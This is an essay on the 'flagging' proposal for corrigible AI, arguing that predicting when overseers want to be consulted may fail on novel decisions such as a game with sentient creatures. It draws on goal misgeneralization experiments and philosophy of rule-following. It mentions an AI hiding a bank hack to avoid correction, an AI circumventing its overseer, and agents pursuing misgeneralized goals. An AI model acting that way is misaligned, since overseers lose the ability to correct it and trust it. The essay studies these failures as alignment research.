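# Why predicting when humans want to be consulted may fail on novel decisions

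## The proposal that an AI should ask when its overseers would want to be asked

People now give AI systems long stretches of work, such as writing software or running a company's computers, and nobody can approve every step in advance. The system has to make most decisions alone and bring some of them back to its overseer, the person or group it acts for. Choosing which ones to bring back is an old problem for anyone who has employed an assistant, and it gets harder when a decision depends on a question of value that people have not settled.

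Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (roughly, building AI that tries to do what people want), listed such decisions in 2018. An AI might have to choose how much risk of extinction to accept in fighting for its overseer's values. Someone might credibly threaten to blow up the world unless the AI hands something over. A competitor might offer a binding deal for both sides to pursue some compromise between their values. Or the AI might want to run simulations detailed enough that the simulated beings could suffer, when nobody understands consciousness well enough to say whether they do.

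One reason to leave such questions to people is that there are no agreed answers to check an AI's answers against. Derek Parfit spent decades on *On What Matters*, trying to get other philosophers to agree about the foundations of ethics, but he persuaded few of them. In population ethics, which asks how to compare futures containing different numbers of people, there are proofs that every possible theory has some implication most people dislike. A developer who trains an AI to answer these questions is therefore giving it somebody's contested view, and if the AI is powerful, a mistake may be permanent.

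Wei Dai's *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019) lists five ways to handle the unsolved philosophical problems that bear on AI. People could solve the important ones first and program in the solutions. They could work out how philosophical reasoning itself works and program that in. AIs could learn such reasoning from humans or from simulations of them. Humanity could halt technological progress some time after AI arrives and spend thousands or millions of years thinking. Or developers could build AIs that defer to their users, some of whom care about getting philosophy right, and that keep those users safe until they find the answers. Dai doubted that any of these would succeed without something going wrong. He added that deferring works only if ignorance of the answers doesn't cause a disaster in the meantime. This condition matters here because an AI that leaves philosophy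 to its users can still settle a philosophical question by accident, if it acts before anyone has noticed the question.

Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), argues that deference isn't enough, because AIs will face philosophical questions that humans can't answer for them. Under the flagging proposal, the AI predicts when its overseer would want to be asked, and then asks. This is meant to work, at least for a while, without the AI having to do philosophy or even recognize it.

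### What "corrigible" means

The proposal grew out of discussions of corrigibility, a term with a narrow and a broad sense. In the narrow sense, an AI is corrigible if it lets people change it or switch it off. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a 2026 machine-learning paper, uses the term this way for goals that allow changes people request through designated channels. An AI could fully meet that standard without ever volunteering a question, because it would only have to give way when people tried to change it or switch it off.

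Christiano's June 2017 essay *Corrigibility* uses the word very broadly. He wanted AI systems that would help him find out whether he had built the right AI and correct any mistakes, keep him informed and spare him unpleasant surprises, help him make better decisions and clarify his preferences, and leave him in effective control of what he owned. Such an AI has to take initiative, because an overseer cannot ask about something she doesn't know is happening. Max Harms, who proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal, also includes initiative in the concept. In the podcaster Robert Wiblin's summary of Harms's view, a corrigible agent obeys the humans in charge in careful, low-impact ways and proactively reports things that might be going wrong.

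In an April 2018 comment on Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility*, Christiano agreed that nobody had yet defined the broad sense of corrigibility precisely, and said he knew of no training regime he believed would produce it. In discussions that year, Dai imagined an AI that is told to make some money and hacks into a bank without knowing that its user would object. Christiano called this a failure of competence. He thought the AI would be incorrigible if it hid the hack because it knew that discovery would lead to correction. So a corrigible AI can fail to ask because it doesn't know that its user would object. The objection to flagging is about such honest mistakes, so an AI's good intentions alone don't answer it.

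### From spotting philosophy to predicting people

An AI told to stop and ask whenever a decision raises a contested philosophical question may miss many of those decisions, because they rarely look philosophical. On Christiano's list, the deal with the competitor looks like a negotiation, the threat looks like a security incident, and the simulations look like ordinary computing. To recognise that any of them raises a question about value, the AI must already know that a thoughtful person could find something troubling in it, and knowing that is a large part of being good at philosophy.

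The instruction also sets no clear limit on what to flag, because almost any decision raises a philosophical question if examined closely enough. Drawing up a holiday rota raises questions of fairness, and choosing a supplier raises questions about what a company owes to strangers. An AI that flagged all of these would be useless, but to flag only the "really" philosophical ones it would need a view about where philosophy begins, and philosophers disagree about that too.

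Flagging requires the AI to predict what a particular person would want, rather than identify what sort of question it is facing. Predicting what someone would want is a question about psychology, and machine learning is good at predicting people in at least some settings.

Christiano's essay already contains a mechanism for this proposal. He describes an "act-based" agent, which aims to do what its overseer wants in the short term, including how she wants the agent itself to behave. When she presses the off button, the agent switches off because she prefers that, and Christiano sees no need to add anything special to make it do so. In one version, the agent considers an action *a* and predicts how the overseer would answer the question "how happy would you be if I did a?"

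The agent can treat stopping to ask as one more possible action. For a decision *d*, it predicts how happy the overseer would be if it went ahead without asking, and how happy she would be if it asked her first. It flags *d* when the second prediction is higher. Christiano does not spell this out, although he did think a crude model of a person would be enough for the most obvious cases, such as predicting that people do not want their AI to lie to them. No single text states the flagging proposal in full, so this version is reconstructed from his essay and a 2018 exchange about what his approach required of an AI.

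The closest thing to a definition comes from that exchange. Its author is Alex Zhu, who wrote under the name zhukeepa. He takes an agent A that is optimizing for some values V, and an AI system S. Zhu calls S *high-impact calibrated* if it reliably recognises the actions that A, judging by V, would regard as high-impact. Given such an action, S must label it high-impact with a probability of 1 − ε or more, where ε is some small number. As a formula:

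P(S classifies the action as high-impact | A would consider it high-impact with respect to V) ≥ 1 − ε

An action counts if A would consider it high-impact, whatever its impact turns out to be. Zhu himself remarked that people often misjudge impact.

The definition also limits only how often S overlooks an action that A would consider high-impact. It puts no limit on false alarms, so a system that labelled every action high-impact would satisfy it with ε equal to zero. A usable definition must also limit how often the AI raises something the overseer did not want to hear about, because answering questions takes the overseer's time.

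A subtler weakness is that ε is an average over an unspecified population of actions. Suppose that one in ten thousand of the actions A would consider high-impact is of a kind nobody has met before. A system could get all of those wrong and the rest right, and still satisfy the definition with ε at 0.0001. That system would be excellent for ordinary purposes, but it would fail on exactly the hard questions that made people want an AI to consult them in the first place.

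To know when to flag a decision, the AI has to predict the overseer's *consultation wish*, which is her wish to be asked about the decision, as distinct from any view she has on how to decide it. The category "high-impact" doesn't quite capture this, because a person may want a say in something small, such as the wording of a condolence letter, and be relieved to hand over something large, such as the management of her pension. A missed flag is a failure to ask when she wanted to be asked, and a needless flag is a question she did not want. Zhu's bound, applied to flagging, limits only missed flags.

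Zhu offered the definition as part of a criticism. He argued that an AI has to know to check before doing something its overseer would regard as momentous, and that it can learn this only by generalizing from examples. To generalize well, it would need to divide the world into the same categories as its overseer, which he did not expect an AI to learn to do unless it was already much smarter than she was. He claimed only that a badly calibrated AI would be unsafe *even if* it was corrigible, not that it would be incorrigible.

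### Wanting a say without having a view

Christiano's answer to Zhu contains the best argument for flagging. He wrote that an AI can mostly tell that it should check from simple arguments about irreversibility and the consumption of resources. In his example, an AI needs very little sophistication to notice that a binding agreement constraining everything it does from then on is a big deal, though it may need extraordinary sophistication to work out which agreements are good.

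The proposal distinguishes knowing that a person would want a say from knowing what she would (or should) say. For example, a builder who finds human bones under a floor knows to call the owner. The owner has no policy for this and may have no idea what to do, but she still wants the call. The builder can be sure of that without having an opinion on how the bones should be treated.

If an AI can tell when its overseers would want to be asked without knowing how they would answer, it does not have to find the right answer itself, which philosophers have failed to do. It also does not have to predict the overseers' answer, which may not exist.

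People who disagree about the answer to a moral question can still agree that an AI should consult them about it. One overseer might think that only pleasure and pain matter, another might think in terms of rights, and a third might consider the subject a waste of time but want to know when her colleagues are likely to argue over it. Training an AI on their answers would teach it contradictory lessons, but their wishes about when to be consulted might be fairly consistent. The AI's predictions of those wishes can also be checked in ordinary cases, because an overseer can report whether she was glad to be consulted, whereas nobody can mark an AI's answer in population ethics right or wrong in the same way.

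The proposal is a serious one, and a critic should grant that it works for a builder who finds bones under a floor. But the builder is human, grew up among people who bury their dead, and presumably knows that the police deal with such finds. It is less obvious what an AI would do with a discovery that people have no history of handling.

### The game with creatures in it

In December 2018, in an argument about whether people should trust their moral instincts, Dai described someone playing a game on a very powerful future computer who discovers that the game has accidentally evolved a species of seemingly sentient artificial creatures. Dai asked whether it is all right to shut the game down, and whether the answer changes if the player saves it first, saves it but never intends to resume it, or cannot save it but could recreate the same creatures later from a stored random seed. He also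 asked whether it matters if other copies of the game, with identical creatures, are running elsewhere in the galaxy or on the same machine. Dai added that always keeping the game running is not a safe default, because if shutting it down is fine, keeping it on could waste a great deal of computing power that might have done some good.

Dai was criticizing human intuition, which he thought comes from a narrow range of experience and deserves little trust outside it. His example does not involve an AI deciding whether to consult anyone.

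In the adapted version, an AI manages the machines of a computing centre, and its overseer, the woman who runs the centre, has told it to free up capacity. The AI finds a large program that no customer is using and is about to shut it down. The program is a game in which the creatures evolved, and nobody has ever said whether the AI should ask about something like this. The creatures and the variations on the case are Dai's, but the AI, the order to free up capacity and the missing instruction are additions. They change the question from whether it is all right to shut the game down, which Dai asked, to one the AI has to answer by prediction, which is whether the overseer would want to be asked first.

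His variations still matter because each could change what she wants. She might want a say before the AI erases the game for good, but be content for it to pause the game and store a copy without asking her. Or she might feel that no one should pause a population of sentient creatures on their own authority. Each variation is a *novel decision*, one that differs from everything she has dealt with before in some way that could affect whether she wants to be asked.

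### Four readings of what the overseer wants

The phrase "what the overseer would want to be asked about" has at least four meanings, which imply different instructions for the AI in the computing centre.

The *stated* reading goes by what she has said. Suppose her standing orders are to close any unused program without asking her, and to ask before deleting a customer's files. The game is an unused program and belongs to no customer, so on this reading the AI follows her wishes exactly by shutting it down without asking.

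On the *told-now* reading, whether the AI should ask depends on what she would say if it described the situation to her before acting. If the AI told her that one of the games had produced creatures that seem to feel things, and that it was about to close that game, she would almost certainly reply that she wants to be asked about that. The AI has to predict this reply, because asking her whether to ask is already asking. But her reply depends on the description. If the AI had written only that it was about to close a game taking up two fifths of the machines, she would have told it to go ahead. The AI therefore has to choose which facts to mention before it can predict her reply, and a poor choice can make the prediction wrong.

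The *afterwards* reading uses her judgment after the event. Suppose the AI shut the game down without asking and told her that evening, and the freed machines went to a hospital whose calculations could not wait. She might well be relieved that she didn't have to make the choice. If the AI had asked first and the hospital's job had still finished in time, she might equally have been glad that it asked. Her judgment depends partly on what the AI did and how things turned out, which makes it a difficult target for the AI.

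On reflection, after months of reading and argument about artificial minds and with nobody waiting for an answer, the overseer might conclude that she should have had a say much earlier, when the creatures were starting to evolve and it was still possible to prevent the situation. Or she might conclude that the decision was never hers to make alone.

So the same woman gives four different answers about the same game: "don't ask", "ask", "thank heaven you didn't ask" and "you should have asked weeks ago". Each answer correctly reports a different thing she wants.

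The stated reading is too narrow to guide flagging, because the overseer's standing orders were never about creatures. The reflective reading is the most attractive in principle but the most dangerous to build on. Christiano's essay explains the danger by discussing designs in which an AI infers its overseer's values and defers to her only as a means to serving them. If the values it infers differ even slightly from what she would conclude on reflection, the AI and the overseer become adversaries, and the AI has a motive to circumvent her. Christiano's own agent works from short-term preferences and a question posed before it acts, so it is closest to the told-now reading.

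The told-now reading is also the fairest test of the proposal. If the AI had to predict what the overseer would conclude after months of philosophy, flagging would require philosophy more or less by definition, and the critic would win too easily. On the told-now reading, the AI only has to predict what an ordinary, busy person would say this afternoon, given a fair description. Dai worried that a stream of questions from an AI might corrupt the judgment of the person answering them. That worry applies more to this reading than to the others, but it concerns what happens after the AI has decided to ask, while the objection to flagging concerns the decision itself.

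### The objection, step by step

In the simplest version of the proposal, the AI in the computing centre infers her wishes from a *consultation record*, the stored past cases that show when she did and did not want to be asked. A *candidate rule* is any rule for when to ask that fits every case in that record.

1. The AI learns when to ask from a finite record of familiar cases.
2. Several candidate rules fit that record and disagree about novel decisions.
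3. Only the overseers' reasons for caring about being asked pick out the right rule.
4. Working out what those reasons cover in a new case is philosophical work.

Therefore, on novel decisions, flagging needs the philosophical competence that its supporters meant it to replace.

An AI might have to decide whether to ask its overseer before destroying creatures in a game. Her record might show that she wanted to be asked before the AI deleted customers' files or cancelled a paid contract, but not before it closed idle programs or restarted a server. "Ask before doing anything a customer might complain about" fits those cases, and so does "Ask before destroying anything that cannot be restored" if the contract could not be renewed. The creatures cannot be restored, but they are not customers, so the AI would stop to ask under only the second rule. The record gives it no reason to prefer either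 rule.

Christiano noted that his discussion of how easily an AI can predict its overseer applies mostly on the training distribution, meaning to cases like those the system learned from. He set aside whether the predictor stays reliable on other cases, which is the question this objection raises. He thought the most plausible remedy was adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make the system fail and train it on them. He also granted that learned corrigibility does not adequately protect against failures of this kind.

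Premise 3 depends on why the overseer wanted to be asked about the customers' files. If she feared lawsuits, that reason does not apply to the creatures. If she did not want irreplaceable things to be lost while she was in charge, her reason does apply to them, but a stored copy may be enough to satisfy her. If she was concerned for whoever might get hurt, a stored copy addresses much less of her concern, because the creatures may be suffering while the game runs, and she might want to hear about them even if nobody was planning to shut anything down.

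The argument depends most on premise 4, which is also the least obvious of the four. Someone who accepts the first three could still say that finding out a person's reasons is psychology, and that seeing what those reasons apply to is common sense. To defend the premise, the critic has to show that deciding whether "whoever might get hurt" includes a creature in a game requires taking a position on what being hurt is, or on who counts as someone.

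The objection is only that noticing a question takes some philosophy. It does not imply that the AI must know whether the creatures are sentient, or whether shutting them down is wrong. Christiano's distinction between noticing a question and answering it still holds, and noticing may take much less philosophy than answering.

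## Why past records fit many rules that disagree about new cases

The first two premises are claims about evidence, and together they describe *underdetermination*, in which the evidence fits several rules that disagree about new cases. Philosophers have long worried about this problem, and two of their best-known examples, "grue" and "quus", seem to support the critic of flagging. The critic has to use them carefully, though, because each can also support a broader conclusion than the critic wants.

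### Emeralds and customers' files

Nelson Goodman, a twentieth-century American philosopher, asked why some generalizations gain support from their instances while others don't. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity is evidence that all copper does. But if one man in a room is a third son, that is no evidence that all the men in the room are, even though the inference has the same form.

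Suppose every decision the overseer wanted to be asked about affected a customer. This might be because she cares about customers in particular, or because customers are the only people who ever lose anything in her business. The record would look the same in either case.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains Goodman's invented word "grue" with a gemologist who has examined many emeralds before some future time *t* and found them all green. A thing is grue if someone examines it before *t* and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald the gemologist has examined is therefore grue as well as green. These observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, but the two hypotheses predict different colours for the first emerald examined after *t*.

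Goodman argued that whether a word's definition has to mention a time depends on which words a speaker starts with, so mentioning a time doesn't disqualify "grue". Let "bleen" apply to things examined before *t* if they are blue, and to all other things if they are green. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would then have to mention *t* to define "green", which applies to things examined before *t* if they are grue, and to all other things if they are bleen. Nothing in the logic or grammar of the two languages makes one more natural than the other.

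A grue-like consultation rule is easy to make up. "Ask before deleting a customer's files until the end of this year, and never ask after that" fits everything the overseer has wanted so far. This rule isn't a serious worry, and Goodman had an account of why. People have made many more predictions with "green" than with "grue", so "green" is better *entrenched*, and when two hypotheses have the same track record, Goodman prefers the one with the better entrenched words. On the same grounds, he would prefer the plain rule, "Ask before deleting a customer's files", to the year-end rule.

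But the rules that trouble the critic use ordinary words. People have predicted one another's behaviour for thousands of years by asking what somebody owns, who might get hurt and what the neighbours would say. When two conflicting hypotheses both fit the evidence and neither has the better entrenched words, Goodman calls both "nonprojectible", meaning that the evidence doesn't justify extending either one to new cases. The grue example proves that rival rules always exist, which is nearly trivial, but the practical trouble comes from rivals whose words are equally well entrenched.

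Goodman's point about starting vocabularies does matter for machines, though. The categories that are natural for a trained network depend on the network, and they may differ from those that are natural for the overseer.

### What "quus" adds

Saul Kripke gives an arithmetic example in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes a person who has never dealt with numbers larger than 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quaddition, which gives the ordinary sum for numbers below 57 and 5 otherwise. If so, the answer that agrees with her past use is 5. All her earlier sums fit both functions, and infinitely many others.

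Kripke's sceptical problem resembles grue with numbers, but its conclusion is stranger. The sceptic allows the person a perfect memory and access to every fact about her own mind and behaviour, and still claims that none of those facts makes it true that she meant plus. The sceptic therefore doubts whether there is any fact about what she meant. Kripke called this conclusion "insane and intolerable", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* point out that he was presenting the argument as it had struck him, without endorsing it.

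A critic of flagging has good reason not to rely on the conclusion that nobody ever means one thing rather than another. If that were true, there would be no fact about what the overseer wanted even in familiar cases, and the critic's own premises would mean nothing. On the told-now reading of her wishes, the critic doesn't need the conclusion anyway, because she would give some reply to a description of the game, whether or not anything in her past settled it in advance. The critic can make the ordinary claim that the record alone doesn't reveal what that reply would be.

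Kripke considers the objection that a person who can add has learned a general instruction, not just a list of past sums. His sceptic replies that the words of the instruction are open to deviant readings too. An overseer faces a mild version of this problem if she adds a written rule to the consultation record, such as "ask before doing lasting damage". Her rule eliminates a great many candidates, but the AI learned what "damage" covers from cases of lost files and broken machines, and it still has to decide whether closing the game is damage.

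### Five hundred cases and three rules

A worked example shows how much a record can and cannot do. Take 500 recorded cases from the computing centre and three candidate rules:

- the *ownership rule*: ask before permanently destroying something a person owns or relies on;
- the *harm rule*: ask before permanently harming any being that can be harmed;
- the *criticism rule*: ask before doing what the public would criticize.

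Suppose all three fit the past records. In every case where the overseer wanted to be asked, the AI was about to destroy something a customer depended on, the loss would have done that customer lasting harm, and the public would have criticized the company for it. None of this was true in the other cases.

Suppose also that before seeing any cases, the AI gives the ownership rule a probability of 0.90, the harm rule 0.08 and the criticism rule 0.02. These numbers are made up, and leaving no probability for other rules is a simplification. Bayes' rule then gives the probabilities the AI should have after seeing the record:

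P(rule | record) = P(record | rule) × P(rule) ÷ P(record)

If the overseer always follows her rule, her recorded wishes have a probability of 1 under each of the three rules. The AI therefore multiplies each starting probability by the same number, so their ratio stays at 45 to 4 to 1.

The three rules still fit the record equally well if the overseer sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose the overseer ticks the wrong box in 5% of cases, and 25 of the 500 entries conflict with the rules for this reason. Each rule then gives the record a probability of 0.95⁴⁷⁵ × 0.05²⁵. Because this probability is the same for all three rules, it cancels out when they are compared. The same would be true of another 50,000 familiar cases.

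A large record is still useful because it is very good at eliminating rules that fail on familiar cases. Suppose the rule "ask before deleting anything larger than a gigabyte" fails to match the overseer's decision in 1% of familiar cases. With no box-ticking errors, the chance of finding no contradiction in 500 cases is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, and the chance of finding none in 50,000 is effectively zero. Because such rules are eliminated, an AI with a large record will do extremely well in any test made of familiar cases, whichever of the three surviving rules it has learned.

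Now the AI reaches the game. Nobody owns the creatures or relies on them. Companies delete old games all the time, so assume that the public wouldn't object. Only the harm rule calls for a question, provided that the creatures can be harmed. The AI therefore puts the chance that the overseer wants to be asked at 8%, and if it simply acts on the likelier prediction, it shuts the game down. (Its designers could instead have it ask whenever its candidate rules disagree, a remedy with its own costs.)

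Suppose a tester puts the case to the overseer first, and she says that of course she wants to be asked. If she never ticks the wrong box, this one answer eliminates the ownership and criticism rules outright. Even with the 5% error rate, it moves the probabilities further than everything before it:

| Rule | At the start | After 500 familiar cases | After 50,000 more | After one answer about the game |
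|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| Harm | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| Criticism | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

A single answer doesn't always eliminate this many rules. If she had said not to bother her, that would have eliminated the harm rule but not the ownership or criticism rules. To distinguish between those two, the tester would need a case like a tasteless advertising slogan, which would annoy a lot of people without destroying anything.

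A developer might have been able to separate the rules before the game turned up by using the case of rats under the floor of the computing centre. Nobody owns the rats, poison harms them permanently, and few members of the public would complain. If the overseer wants to be asked before the AI orders the poison, that is good evidence for the harm rule. If she doesn't, the harm rule as worded is wrong, but she might still want to be asked about creatures that think and talk. Capturing that preference would take a fourth rule, which wasn't on the list. Real learners have this problem all the time, since nobody gives them a short list of rules that includes the true one.

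A real record would also be messier than this one. Five hundred actual cases would probably include an embarrassing press release or a bird's nest in a cooling unit, and such odd cases distinguish between rules that otherwise fit the record equally well. Premise 2 can allow for this, because it requires only that for some novel decisions, no recorded case distinguishes between the rules that disagree about them. That seems safe to assume, since the record is finite and decisions can differ in endlessly many respects.

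### Agents that kept their skills and chased the wrong goal

Researchers have deliberately built situations like this to see which rule a system learns. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play the video game CoinRun using reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives it its only reward, worth 10. In the training levels the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same reward.

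The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still handled the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. It is a failure of *out-of-distribution generalization*, which is how a trained system behaves on inputs unlike those in its training. An agent that lost its skills would often be safer, because it would usually do little rather than work efficiently toward the wrong goal.

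The agent had plenty of experience. A program generates CoinRun levels so that agents keep meeting new layouts and cannot rely on memorization. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, reported the same failure in an agent trained on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps. The layouts varied, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, so the levels contained no evidence about which goal was intended. The 50,000 extra cases in the worked example don't help for the same reason.

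Langosco and colleagues also found that the agents became much better at going for the coin when it was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels, and that more variation helped further. In a consultation record of 500 cases, 2% is ten cases. Ten might not be enough, because the game agents could play their unusual levels many times over, but the result suggests that a small share of cases where the rules disagree can help more than a large number where they agree.

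The researchers knew which feature to vary, however, because they had designed the test around the coin's position. In a maze version of the experiment, they trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly within increasingly large regions around that corner. The agents improved, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. A developer who varies the familiar cases only slightly might see a similar partial improvement.

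Another maze experiment comes closest to the overseer's case. The reward in training was a yellow diagonal line, and in the test the agent had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials. Nothing in the training favoured colour over shape, so the preference came from the agent's own biases as a learner. This is a practical example of Goodman's point about starting vocabularies. Just as the training reward was always both yellow and a line, the customers in the consultation record are always both people who own things and beings that can be hurt.

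*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that learned the wrong rule about when to ask questions. The researchers gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues in which a computer evaluates expressions such as x + y − 3 and asks the user for the values it doesn't know. Every sample had exactly two unknowns. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns well. When there were none, it asked redundant questions such as "What's 6?", although the prompt told it to give the answer once it knew all the values. In every sample the computer had needed to ask something before answering, and the model had learned to treat asking as part of the task.

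In another experiment, Shah and colleagues trained an agent that went wrong even though its training contained evidence that could distinguish the rules. The agent earned a reward for collecting apples and a penalty when monsters caught it, and it could pick up shields for protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present, so shields were nearly always worth having. In longer episodes, the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. It had never earned a reward for a shield, but an agent that overvalued shields did well enough in training that the fault wasn't corrected. Training on episodes of 100 steps, which included stretches without monsters, fixed the problem. Similarly, including one bird's nest among an overseer's 500 training cases may not be enough if a rule that ignores the nest still gets the other 499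 right.

Shah and colleagues trace many such failures to features that stayed the same throughout training and that nobody thought to vary. In their imagined example, an assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic goes on booking restaurants during it. Its data never recorded the absence of a pandemic, because that was true throughout its training. In the computing centre's record, the fixed feature is that everyone who could be hurt was human, and usually an account holder.

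These experiments don't show how likely such failures are. Shah and colleagues say that they designed many of their examples to go wrong, and that the examples therefore reveal little about frequency. The experiments are also old for this field. Each game agent learned from a single game, and we can't use a language model that asked "What's 6?" in 2022 to predict the behavior of models that now write software for hours at a time. The experiments still show that correct feedback on familiar cases can leave the wrong rule in place. They can't show how often current language models make the corresponding mistake about when to consult someone, which is a separate empirical question.

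There is some evidence on the other side. *CoinRun* also reports that an agent learned to pursue the coin when it continued learning in levels where the coin had moved, even though it received no information about rewards there. So unlabelled experience of new situations can help a system distinguish between goals that previously led to the same behaviour. But that agent could practise in the changed levels, whereas the AI in the computing centre may encounter its first game with creatures in it only once, while under orders to free up capacity.

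### What an asking phase proves

Developers might hope to avoid these problems by having the AI ask about everything that looks ethically delicate at first, then giving it more freedom as it proves reliable. Dai and Christiano debated what such a period would prove in the comments under Dai's essay *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”*. In the essay, Dai had objected to designs that use human philosophers as a "black box", relying on their judgment without anyone understanding how philosophical thinking works. He thought such designs were hard to test.

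Christiano answered by asking Dai to imagine being an AI whose overseer was a superintelligent alien with very different values, and whether he could still serve it well. Dai agreed that he probably could, as long as he was no smarter than the alien. He would avoid anything it would find terrible, acquire resources and leave it in control. But if the alien came to trust him and raised his abilities above its own, he might decide that his model of its values was good enough to act on directly, and be wrong in some subtle and disastrous way. His earlier good behaviour would have been poor evidence about whether he would make this mistake. Dai later argued that, similarly, an AI's behaviour while it asks its overseer about every ethical question is little evidence of how well its design handles philosophy.

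Christiano was unconvinced. He expected an AI to make fewer mistakes of this kind as it became smarter. He also thought an AI that saw a risk of catastrophe could choose the more conservative plan and cite the risk as its reason. He doubted that there were many hard ethical questions. He thought that if people had been trying to promote his own values with the policies available at the time, asking him a dozen or so questions would have secured well over 99% of the potential value.

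Dai was worried about AIs that answer philosophical questions for themselves, which flagging is meant to avoid. His remark about the asking phase also applies to flagging, for a simpler reason. An AI that asks about everything can't miss a flag. The phase may produce an excellent record, since the overseer gives a verdict on every case, but it doesn't test whether the AI can choose what to flag, which it will have to do when the phase ends. The AI can also ask only about the questions it recognises as ethical. If it regards the game as one more unused program, it will close the game during the asking phase without asking, and its conduct will look faultless.

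Christiano's reply is strong where mistakes come from poor reasoning, since a smarter AI will be better at noticing that a contract is binding or that a deletion can't be reversed. The reply is weaker where several rules fit the record equally well, because reasoning about the record can't show which rule is right. A smarter AI would have to learn that from another source, such as the human writing it was trained on. Christiano's dozen questions would be enough only if the AI already knew which questions to ask.

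### Why weather forecasters are better off

Underdetermination alone doesn't show that flagging will fail, because all learning from experience has the same problem. Weather records, for example, fit the rule that the usual patterns will hold until next Thursday and then stop, but forecasters can still make useful predictions.

This objection is right that premises 1 and 2 alone show only that the record doesn't settle the matter, not that the AI will settle it badly. Shah and colleagues similarly concede that the idea of goal misgeneralization shows only that both the intended and the unintended goal are possible, and that a system's built-in biases will typically make one much more likely. If the AI in the worked example had given the harm rule a starting probability of 0.90, it would have asked about the creatures, and nobody would have thought its record inadequate. So the critic has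 to show that induction works less well for people's wishes about consultation than for the weather.

A weather forecaster finds out every day whether it rained, so over a career she can check thousands of forecasts, including some for kinds of storms she has rarely seen. An AI predicting when humans want to be consulted gets feedback mainly on familiar decisions. If one decision in 10,000 is of a new kind, even a diligent overseer will have judged very few such decisions by the time an important one arrives.

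A forecaster also finds out whether it rained, whatever the forecast was, but an AI that fails to ask may get no evidence that it should have. The overseer never learns that there was a decision, and the case may be recorded as one where she raised no objection. In the worked example, suppose that the AI closes the game, nobody notices, and the system records her silence as a sign that she didn't want to be asked. With the same 5% error rate, the probability of the harm rule falls from 8% to about 0.5%, so the AI's mistake makes it more confident that it was right not to ask.

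A lack of complaints is also biased evidence. Customers complain when the AI destroys something they relied on, and the public complains when it does something unpopular, so those missed flags tend to come to light. The creatures in the game can't complain, so the mistakes most likely to stay hidden are those that only the harm rule would have prevented.

It is worth having an overseer review a random sample of the decisions on which the AI didn't consult her, but she will rarely see new kinds of decisions this way. If she reviews one decision in a hundred and one in 10,000 is of a new kind, she will see about one of a new kind for every million decisions the AI makes. She will recognise it only if the log gives more detail than "closed unused program, freed two fifths of capacity".

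Meteorologists also know roughly what to measure, because physics gives them reasons to think that pressure, temperature and humidity matter. The computing centre's log records owners, file sizes and running times because those were useful for running the centre, but it has no column for whether anything inside a program might suffer. A learner that has only the log can't discover a rule that depends on a missing column, however many rows it gets.

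All three disadvantages are matters of degree, and meteorology has them too when the climate moves outside the range of past measurements. Developers can also reduce them without waiting for events, by writing out a thousand imaginary situations and asking the overseer whether she would want to be consulted in each. The CoinRun results are a reason to take this seriously, since a few well-chosen cases might distinguish between rules that fit the past records equally well but disagree about important new cases. But someone has to think of those cases, and people will only list games with sentient creatures if they have already thought that such creatures might matter. For decisions that nobody thought to list, the AI will have to rely on whatever rule it has learned.

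## Whether extending the pattern requires knowing why the overseers cared

A human assistant who came across the game with creatures in it would probably think about why her employer had wanted to hear about deleted files, and whether the same worry applied to the creatures, rather than search her memory for the most similar deleted file. According to Premise 3, this kind of reasoning is necessary, because only the overseers' reasons for caring about being asked can identify the right rule. The premise could be false if enough varied cases would reveal the rule without the reasons, or if the reasons don't settle the new case either.

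Philosophers have argued about a similar premise since 1981, when John McDowell published "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following". He considered whether someone who doesn't understand the point of a word of praise or blame could still learn what it applies to.

### What cruel acts have in common

McDowell's opponents were non-cognitivists, who think that value judgements express attitudes rather than describe facts. "Thick" concepts such as cruelty seem to describe and evaluate at once. Croom's *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein’s Rule-Following Considerations* summarizes the non-cognitivist view that such a concept separates into a descriptive part and an evaluative part, and that a person can master the descriptive part alone. On this view, an outsider who doesn't disapprove of cruelty could learn which neutral feature prompts other people's disapproval, and classify new acts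 as well as they do.

McDowell's argument against this has four steps.

1. Two acts cannot differ in cruelty unless they also differ in some other way. Both sides accept this.
2. It doesn't follow that all cruel acts share some neutral feature that other acts lack. A list of them in neutral terms could be as long as anyone likes and still show no common thread.
3. In that case no neutral word covers exactly the cruel acts, so there is no neutral word for the outsider to learn.
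4. The outsider then has nothing to carry over from the listed acts to a new one. To see why the acts on the list belong together, he may need to understand the word "cruel" itself.

Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes examples from Margaret Little. Kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, but the pain a doctor inflicts during a spinal tap is not. Anyone who knows what cruelty is sees the difference at once, but it is hard to state without using the word "cruel" or a closely related one. Philosophers call such a concept "shapeless".

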